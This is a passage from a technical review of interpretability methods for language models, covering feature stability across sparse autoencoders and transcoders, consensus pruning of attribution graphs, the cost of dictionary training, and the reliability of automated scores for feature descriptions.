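Retraining a dictionary can change which features are available to the graph. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. In Pythia, larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

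Using nine SAEs did not solve the problem, because about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text, and its description predicted its activations well. The most similar feature in another SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

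In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked how much the unmatched features matter. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match.

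The unstable features activated less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency. The unstable features also spanned similar subspaces in different SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

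Neither study traced circuits or tested transcoders. If transcoders behave similarly, graphs built from two different dictionaries would have partly different nodes, but the most influential features would be more likely to appear in both.

Ameisen and colleagues found that features became more specific as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary may explain more of the computation but split one concept across more nodes. They collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no single feature that was active on all of them.

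The choice between cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders can change the mechanism that a graph shows. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this exchange. Its average path from prompt to output is shorter (2.3 steps versus 3.7), but the model may actually perform some of the missing steps.

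*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model that computes logical functions by a known method. The CLT reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Common sparsity penalties can favour this, probably because one feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the paper reports that the two types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied CLTs to the greater-than task, and its account also differs in places from the circuit previously found by patching.

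### Voting over pruning settings

Even with a fixed dictionary, the pruned graph depends on the thresholds. *CIRCUS* measures this by pruning one attribution graph under many settings and giving each edge an inclusion frequency:

s(e) = pruned graphs that contain edge e / all pruned graphs

The strict consensus circuit contains only edges that appear in every graph. Edges that appear in at least half of the graphs, but not all, count as "contingent", and the rest count as "noise".

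This works only if no setting is stricter than all the others for both nodes and edges. If every pruned graph contains the next smaller one, the consensus is just the smallest graph. *CIRCUS* avoids this by combining a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold in some settings, and doing the reverse in others. With nine such settings, the pruned graphs had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B.

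The main trade-off is between the size of a circuit and the influence it retains, which *CIRCUS* defines as the circuit's share of the total absolute edge weight. With 25 settings, the strict consensus had between 180 and 265 edges and retained 72% to 74% of the influence. Another analysis started with a consensus from three settings and added edges from what was left of the graph:

| Circuit | Edges | Influence retained |
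|---|---|---|
| Strict consensus | 625 | 78% |
| Compact extension | 9,546 | 91% |
| Full extension, pruned again | 18,690 | 94% |
| Full extension | 36,350 | 96% |

Raising the retained influence from 78% to 91% therefore takes about 15 times as many edges. However, the three settings were nested, so the 625-edge circuit is just the graph from the strictest setting. The headline claim that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all settings appears to be based on the same case.

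The percentages are also doubtful. *CIRCUS* reports that the consensus edges retain 78% of the influence and that the contingent edges carry another 45%, but under its own definition, two separate sets of edges cannot hold more than 100% in total.

A patching test gives better evidence that the consensus nodes matter. On 20 prompts, *CIRCUS* copied their activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes in the union. The vote takes 0.19 seconds once the graph exists. But it only checks robustness to the pruning thresholds, so an edge that survives every setting could still disappear with a new dictionary.

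### The cost of dictionaries

Training the dictionary takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. A CLT needs a separate decoder for every pair of earlier and later layers, so its size grows roughly with the square of the model's depth. Once trained, however, it can be used on any prompt, whereas a component-level search must be repeated for each task.

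Open software has made circuit tracing more accessible. The library circuit-tracer computes and prunes attribution graphs and runs interventions on them. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe a library that also trains the dictionaries. They trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours with eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations during training from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training directly for a higher replacement score gave unstable results, so they train for accurate reconstruction instead.

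Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster by fixing the total number of active features and processing only those. Larger dictionaries still bring diminishing returns. In their tests, doubling the number of features in the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by only about 11%.

### Grouping features automatically

After pruning, an analyst still has to interpret the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". In a graph for the acronym "NDAG", for instance, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features' decoder vectors or connections, but no method covered all the groups they needed. Experienced analysts reportedly take about two hours per prompt.

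*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes variations that mention Texas, Austin or capitals in other ways. Fixed rules then classify each feature by the words on which it activates. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into the Texas group, and one that peaks just before "Austin" goes into a group for producing "Austin".

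In Gemma-2-2B, this method put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. When only grouped features counted as explained, the replacement score was 0.53 and the completeness score was 0.83. A published manual grouping used 21 features and scored 0.30 for replacement and 0.70 for completeness. The automatic groups explain more of the graph, but they also contain over 20 times as many features.

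Birardi and Paulo tested whether the groups have the expected effect by suppressing the features for one entity and amplifying those for another. They counted the swap as successful if the model's answer changed to match the second entity. They compared the results with those for random features from the same layers and for the most influential features regardless of group.

| Question | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
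|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups did much better than the controls on the first three questions, and attention could change, unlike in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues. But a swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the method also searched for an effective amplification strength. The controls had the same strength search but fewer combinations.

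Human-made groups were available only for the Dallas graph. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from each of 49 other state capitals to Austin, and succeeded 40 times with the automatic groups and 38 times with the human-made ones. In both cases the features to suppress came from the automatic method, so the comparison covers only the features to amplify. The swaps show that the groups contain features with the right effect on the answer, but they do not test whether the edges between the groups describe the steps the model took to reach it.

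## Scoring a written description of a feature

Analysts use feature descriptions to interpret an attribution graph, so a wrong description can make an accurate graph misleading. Dictionaries have far too many features for people to describe or check by hand, so language models do both.

### From activating text to a description

The method was first used on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe a GPT-2 neuron from texts that activated it. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of texts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the descriptions imperfect. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found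 that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE features. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature activates.
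2. Show the explainer 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to the scorer with a mixture of activating and non-activating passages, and test how well it tells them apart.

The choice of passages in the second step affects the description. An explainer given only the strongest activations writes a concise description that often fails on weaker ones, and a test that used only the strongest activations would miss those failures. An explainer given the whole range may write a description that is too broad.

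Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions of a million features with an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $200, while checking them with the cheapest of the three main tests below costs about $5,900.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

**Simulation** is the original test, in which the scorer predicts the activation on every token. With a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones, and bars for their averages, the score is the Pearson correlation

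r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

summed over all tokens in all the texts. Suppose a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 4, 4 and 0. The correlation is 8 / √(12 × 16), or about 0.58. Doubling every prediction would not change it, so the score rewards the right pattern and not the right size.

In **detection**, the scorer judges whether a passage activates the feature. In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might respond to "the" only in legal documents but be described as "the word 'the'". This description scores well in fuzzing because the marks fall on "the" in activating passages and mostly on other words elsewhere. It scores badly in detection because nearly every English passage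 contains "the".

Plain accuracy is a poor summary of the answers when the two kinds of passage are unequal in number. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs typically have 20 activating and five non-activating passages, so a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives each kind equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

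Always answering "yes" then scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as random guessing. Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which chance is also 0.5. AUC is the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with the Llama model costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost at about 1/150 of the 2023 method's, partly because of the switch to open models. The rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the two cheaper tests matched the ratings about as well as simulation or better.

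All three tests measure only how well a description predicts which inputs activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To score such features, they measured how much easier it was for a language model to guess the description after reading text that Gemma wrote with the feature altered. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones.

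### Four measures for different faults

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to show what is wrong with a description. It calls one of them faithfulness, but "description faithfulness" avoids confusion with the faithfulness of circuits.

| Measure | Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts from the description | Is the description precise enough to produce text that activates the feature? |
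| Responsiveness | A language model rates natural passages for the described concept | Is the feature more active when the concept is present? |
| Purity | The same ratings | Do strong activations occur only with that concept? |
| Description faithfulness | The original model writes text while the analyst changes the feature's activation | Does the feature make the model write about the concept? |

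Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

|2 × P(activation with the concept > activation without it) − 1|

where P is the probability for a randomly chosen pair of texts. For clarity, the texts with the concept come from the language model and the others are random natural passages. Responsiveness uses natural passages for both, and leaves out those that express the concept only partly.

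Purity is the average precision. The analyst sorts the rated passages by activation and goes down the list:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the first j passages that contain the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all passages with the concept that are among them. Suppose only two of 100 passages contain the concept, and the feature responds most strongly to an unrelated passage and next to those two. Responsiveness is 2 × 97/98 − 1, or 0.98, because the concept passages beat nearly all the others. Purity is only ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔, or 0.58, because the strongest activation is for something else.

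For description faithfulness, the analyst tries several strengths and keeps the best:

description faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of texts that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any strength. If these are 10% and 55%, the score is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. Circuit faithfulness, by contrast, doesn't involve a description. A feature that helps a model detect a repeated name could be essential to a faithful circuit, yet amplifying it might never make the model generate text about repetition.

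Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high, but clarity is low because texts about ordinary belts do not activate the feature. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers clarity and purity.

They also compared average scores for 1,000 neurons in Gemma-2-2B with those for SAE features from the same layer, using two sizes of SAE:

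| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Description faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The SAE features had higher purity than the neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues suggest that SAE features are so specific that the explainer often describes the concept closely but not exactly. The last column is less comparable between the two, because they scaled each neuron's current activation but set SAE features to multiples of their maximum activation. The measure also does not account for whether the altered model still writes sensible text, and it misses features that suppress a concept.

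Among published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample but worse purity. For SAE features in Gemma, a list of the words most distinctive of the activating passages, chosen by counting words, scored higher on responsiveness than Neuronpedia's descriptions, which were written by a language model (0.72 against 0.67). The list scored lower on purity (0.53 against 0.60) and about the same on clarity (0.42 against 0.43).

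### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

The formula that turns the scorer's judgments into a number can hide a bad description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that the description covers. Precision is the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that are both activating and covered, divided by the number that are at least one of the two.

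| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that activates on pets, recall does not distinguish the description "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and precision does not distinguish it from "dog", which is too narrow. A common check is to ask people whether a description fits the examples that activate the feature most strongly, but this measures only recall.

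Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. Both start with the correct labels for which inputs contain a neuron's concept. The missing-labels check deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels check adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change, and they required this for more than 90% of neurons, both in real models and in simulations.

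Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy and AUC failed the extra-labels check because most concepts are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 passages and its description covers those 10 and 10 others. Balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 9,980/9,990), or 0.9995, which is almost the same as for a perfect description, while IoU is 0.5.

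Detection and fuzzing, which usually rely on balanced accuracy or AUC, can overrate a description that is too broad. If the non-activating passages are a random sample, they will rarely include the cases that such a description gets wrong. Clarity can overrate a description that is too narrow. For a feature that responds to all pets, the description "dogs" gets a high score because texts about dogs activate the feature. Using both kinds of test is therefore more informative than using either alone. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a test much like clarity, except that a language model also writes the neutral texts. Puri and colleagues avoided this because telling a model not to write about a concept may bias what it writes.

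Simulation uses correlation, which passed both checks on random samples of inputs. It failed the extra-labels check on mixed samples, where half of the inputs came from the strongest activations. Simulation commonly uses mixed samples to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones for neurons with known functions. Correlation scored 0.88 on random samples but 0.66 on mixed ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.

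### Answering without the description

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed the texts and the explainer in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and found that scores can be unreliable. Even a stable score may not measure the quality of the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 random SAE features in GPT-2 small to look for ways to pass the tests without the description.

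Neuronpedia had cut most activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the centre token in 91.3% of them. The centre token was almost always marked in these passages and almost never in non-activating ones. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token was marked, without using the description or the text, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had scored the same passages averaged 0.838.

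The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in non-activating passages were in random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A rule based on the number of marks is less affected by this uncertainty. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9, and the count alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, regardless of where the marks were.

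Other pipelines have different cues. Delphi, the open-source software from Paulo and colleagues, marks the same position in every non-activating passage but in only 4.3% of activating passages, so rejecting any passage with a mark there scores 0.978. In OpenAI's simulation data from 2023, the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 was not given the order of the texts, so it could not have used this cue. Still, a scorer can beat GPT-4's correlation without identifying which tokens matter within a text.

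It is unclear whether the language models used the cues in the fuzzing data. Chen checked passages where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The models usually answered these correctly, but there were only 16 per model. The models also tended to be more accurate on features where the mark count was more informative, which could mean that they used the count or that those features were easier.

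Chen also tested whether the centre cue changes which features look well described. For 49 features, a commercial model called Jev simulated activations on the stored passages and on natural text without the cue. The average correlation was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on natural text, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732. The preregistered test did not show that the cue had reordered the features. This is limited reassurance, because the test covered one scorer and one SAE, and on artificial rankings it consistently flagged reordering only when the cue had at least 70% of the weight.

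### Controls and remedies

In a shuffled-description control, the scorer gets the description of a different feature. If the score stays high, it does not depend on having the right description. On the natural text, Jev's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so it was clearly using the descriptions. The correlation for an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

Shuffling the descriptions is not a sufficient control by itself. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's passages, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. Shuffling the descriptions cut this by 69%, which suggests that the scorer depended heavily on them. But the same network trained without descriptions still reached 0.438, 83% of the original score. A wrong description can mislead a scorer, so shuffling may exaggerate how much the right one contributes. Chen therefore recommends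 also reporting the best score that a rule can get on the same passages without the description.

Better test data would remove the cues themselves:

- **Position:** cut the passages so that the peak can fall anywhere. Chen did this for the natural text, and a rule that always predicted the centre token then had a correlation of 0.003.
- **Marks:** choose the marks in non-activating passages from the same distribution as those in activating ones. Chen derived this remedy but did not test it.
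- **Choice of texts:** report how well the scorer finds the right tokens within each text separately from how well it tells active texts from inactive ones. On the natural text, the first part contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331.

The remedy for marks follows from a limit on every rule that uses only the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

D is the total variation distance between the two distributions of marks, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When the marks are matched, D is 0, so no such rule can be expected to beat chance.

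To recompute activations correctly for new passages, Chen had to include the special token that normally opens a text. The typical correlation with Neuronpedia's activations was 0.082 without the token and 0.978 with it.

### Good scores for untrained models

A description can be accurate even if the feature has nothing to do with what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing trained weights with random ones, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test saliency maps. They trained SAEs on the trained and randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE.

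In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A possible explanation is that a random transformer still represents the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one feature's strongest activations were all on "trainers" and another's were all on "papers". These features are easy to describe correctly, but we learn little from them about what a trained model computes.

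Heap and colleagues measured how narrowly each feature was tied to particular tokens by its entropy:

H = −Σ qₜ log qₜ

where qₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top passages. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with a good description score, as a feature for an abstract concept should. High entropy alone means little, since the control with inconsistent tokens had it too.

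The result shows that a high average score is evidence of learned computation only if it clearly exceeds the score for a random model. Heap and colleagues say the result does not rule out that SAEs find something of value in trained models.

### Scoring features without a description

A low score may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or only that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) separates these two cases by testing features without a description. In its intruder test, the judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and must pick out the one that does not, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. The intruder has about as many highlighted tokens as the other passages, which should limit the counting cue that Chen found in fuzzing.

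Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though its scores were usually somewhat lower. Only one feature in seven scored below 30%, so most seemed to have a discernible pattern.

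They also tried a faster method that uses a small model to check whether activating passages resemble one another. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48, probably because it compares whole passages and gives little weight to the highlighted tokens.

The intruder test is useful for comparing dictionaries because no explainer can distort the result. It would probably still give high scores to the single-word features of a random transformer, so it needs the same baseline. It also cannot check the labels on an attribution graph, where the analyst relies on the words themselves.

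## Repeating the scoring with other texts and explainers

A feature's description can score high on one run and low on the next, because the score depends on which texts the analyst uses, which passages the pipeline draws from them, which model writes the description and how that model words it. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much each of these choices affects the scores of SAE features. They did not test whether the scores measure the quality of a description.

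### How much of a score repeats

When an analyst scores the same features several times, the results vary for two reasons. Some features are easier to describe than others, and a single feature gets a somewhat different score on each run. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

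Suppose the between-feature variance is 0.01 and the within-feature variance is 0.03. The ICC is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, so three quarters of the variance in single scores comes from differences between runs on the same feature. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the usual convention of calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and 0.75 or more good.

If the errors in different runs are independent, averaging over several runs divides the within-feature variance by the number of runs. In the example, averaging three runs raises the ICC to 0.5, and averaging nine raises it to 0.75.

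If all the features are about equally easy to describe, the ICC is low even when scores change only a little between runs. The estimate can also be negative, for instance when scores are all high in one run and all low in another, with little consistent difference between features.

Analysts often use scores to pick out the best-described features, so it also matters whether two runs put the same features at the top. The Jaccard index can measure the overlap between the top k features from each run, but some overlap occurs by chance. With N features in total, the index expected from random choices is about

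J_chance = k / (2N − k)

and the lift is the observed index divided by this value. For the top 10 of 250 features, chance gives 10/490, or 0.02. If two top tens share five features, the index is 5/15, and the lift is about 16. A lift of 1 is no better than choosing at random.

### Changing one choice at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for two models: Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They scored descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Each experiment aimed for about 250 active features and varied one of these choices:

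- **Corpus:** they used passages from the Pile (the mixed collection of text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** they took ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, and did this five times. The other experiments always used the ten strongest.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description.
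- **Wording:** they compared the original description with three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
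| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable metric overall, but its stability across draws was still poor. If the errors are independent, an analyst would need to average about five draws on Pythia, and 14 on Apertus, to reach an ICC of 0.5. This is partly because the features barely differed in their detection scores. Each score is based on yes-or-no answers for ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so it moves in steps of 0.05, and the standard deviation between features within a draw was only about one step.

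Simulation scores were stable when only the wording changed, but their ICC fell to about zero across draws. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description in all five draws, roughly "algebraic equations, variable assignments and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the description hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the passages used for scoring. Comparing descriptions across runs would therefore not have revealed the problem.

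Some of this instability may be specific to their pipeline. The average simulation score over all features also varied widely between draws:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages, each over 159 or more features, moved by up to 0.65, and in almost the same way for two unrelated models. Purity showed the same pattern. If the pipeline had drawn passages independently for each feature, most of the variation would have cancelled out in the averages. A shared random seed could cause the shift by selecting passages of the same rank for every feature. However, the feature rankings also changed, which a shift shared by all features would not cause.

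Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable because its ICC was poor for every change, even a paraphrase. But it had the highest ICC of the four across draws. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5, so their version of the test gave little information about any feature. Their conclusion may not apply to the version that Paulo and colleagues tested, which agreed fairly well with human ratings.

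The two explainers had similar average scores. On Pythia, simulation scores averaged 0.74 for Gemini Flash and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. Both explainers are small models of broadly similar ability, so the comparison doesn't show how far a much stronger explainer would change the scores.

Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases it later scored, which could make the scores look more stable than they are. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia stayed about the same for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87) but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

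### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Researchers often use description scores to compare SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the effect of the four pipeline choices with that of changing the SAE's architecture. They tested three architectures: a standard SAE; BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active features over a batch of tokens; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

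They modelled each score as an overall average plus separate random effects for the feature and for each choice, then estimated the variance of each effect. The table gives the percentages for Pythia and then Apertus.

| Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
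| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Together, the four pipeline choices accounted for more of the variance than architecture did on every metric in both models. The largest single pipeline source also accounted for more than architecture every time, which is a harder test to pass than comparing the sum of four sources with one. The percentages add up to about 100 without including differences between features, so they appear to be shares of the variance from these five sources only. They also depend on how different the options were. Source code is very unlike encyclopedia articles, whereas the two explainers were deliberately similar.

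Architecture had its largest share, 15%, for detection on Apertus. The BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 there and the Matryoshka SAE 0.62, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Van der Ben and colleagues nevertheless describe all the architectural differences on that model as small. In the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, so the gap may come from something other than architecture.

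On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.44 standard deviations below the standard SAE on simulation, but the two were almost equal on fuzzing. Researchers who use only one metric, one corpus and one draw could easily mistake an effect of their pipeline for a difference in SAE quality.

### Stable averages and different top features

On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but pairs of draws shared, on average, less than one of their ten best features. The table gives the lift for the top ten, again for Pythia and then Apertus.

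| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7 / 1.0 | 4.3 / 9.2 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 3.9 / 4.6 |
| Draw | 0.8 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
| Explainer | 12.2 / 6.1 | 2.6 / 6.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 | 20.8 / 3.8 |
| Wording | 28.2 / 43.8 | 42.9 / 43.8 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 42.9 / 30.2 |

A lift of 42.9 corresponds to nine shared features out of ten, so paraphrasing hardly changed the top of the detection ranking on Pythia. Switching the explainer changed it a lot, even though the ICC was 0.75. Detection scores are coarse, so many features probably tie near the top, and a one-step change in score is enough to reorder them.

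Repeating the scoring may leave the average score unchanged, but an analyst who steers a model with the ten best-described features would use a different ten each time.

### Which changes should leave a score alone

A reliable score should barely change after a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, or after a new random draw from the same pool of passages. Changing the explainer should make no difference if the score is supposed to measure how interpretable the feature is, but if it is supposed to measure the quality of a description, a better description should score higher.

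Changing the corpus can reveal a real property of a feature, which may have a clear meaning in one kind of text and not in another. On the Pile, C4 and code, one Pythia feature got descriptions of products, technical text or code comments, with simulation scores from 0.74 to 0.81. On Wikipedia, its description was about disclosures and directives, and the score fell to 0.44. Another Pythia feature got a description about bacteria on the Pile and one about computer viruses on code. Both scored well (0.87 and 0.79), and van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature represents a broader idea of infection.

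They argue that such differences cannot explain all the instability, because simulation rankings also changed completely between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. Scoring the features on two separate samples of the Pile would be a useful control. If those rankings differed just as much, the change of corpus would explain little of the instability.

Scores can also stay similar when the description changes. For one Apertus feature, the explainer described headings when given text from the Pile, attributed statements when given Wikipedia, and assembly language when given code. The simulation scores were 0.68, 0.82 and 0.82, although the three descriptions have no obvious common meaning. Each description may fit the passages from its own corpus but not the feature's general behavior. An analyst could check this by scoring each description on the other corpora.

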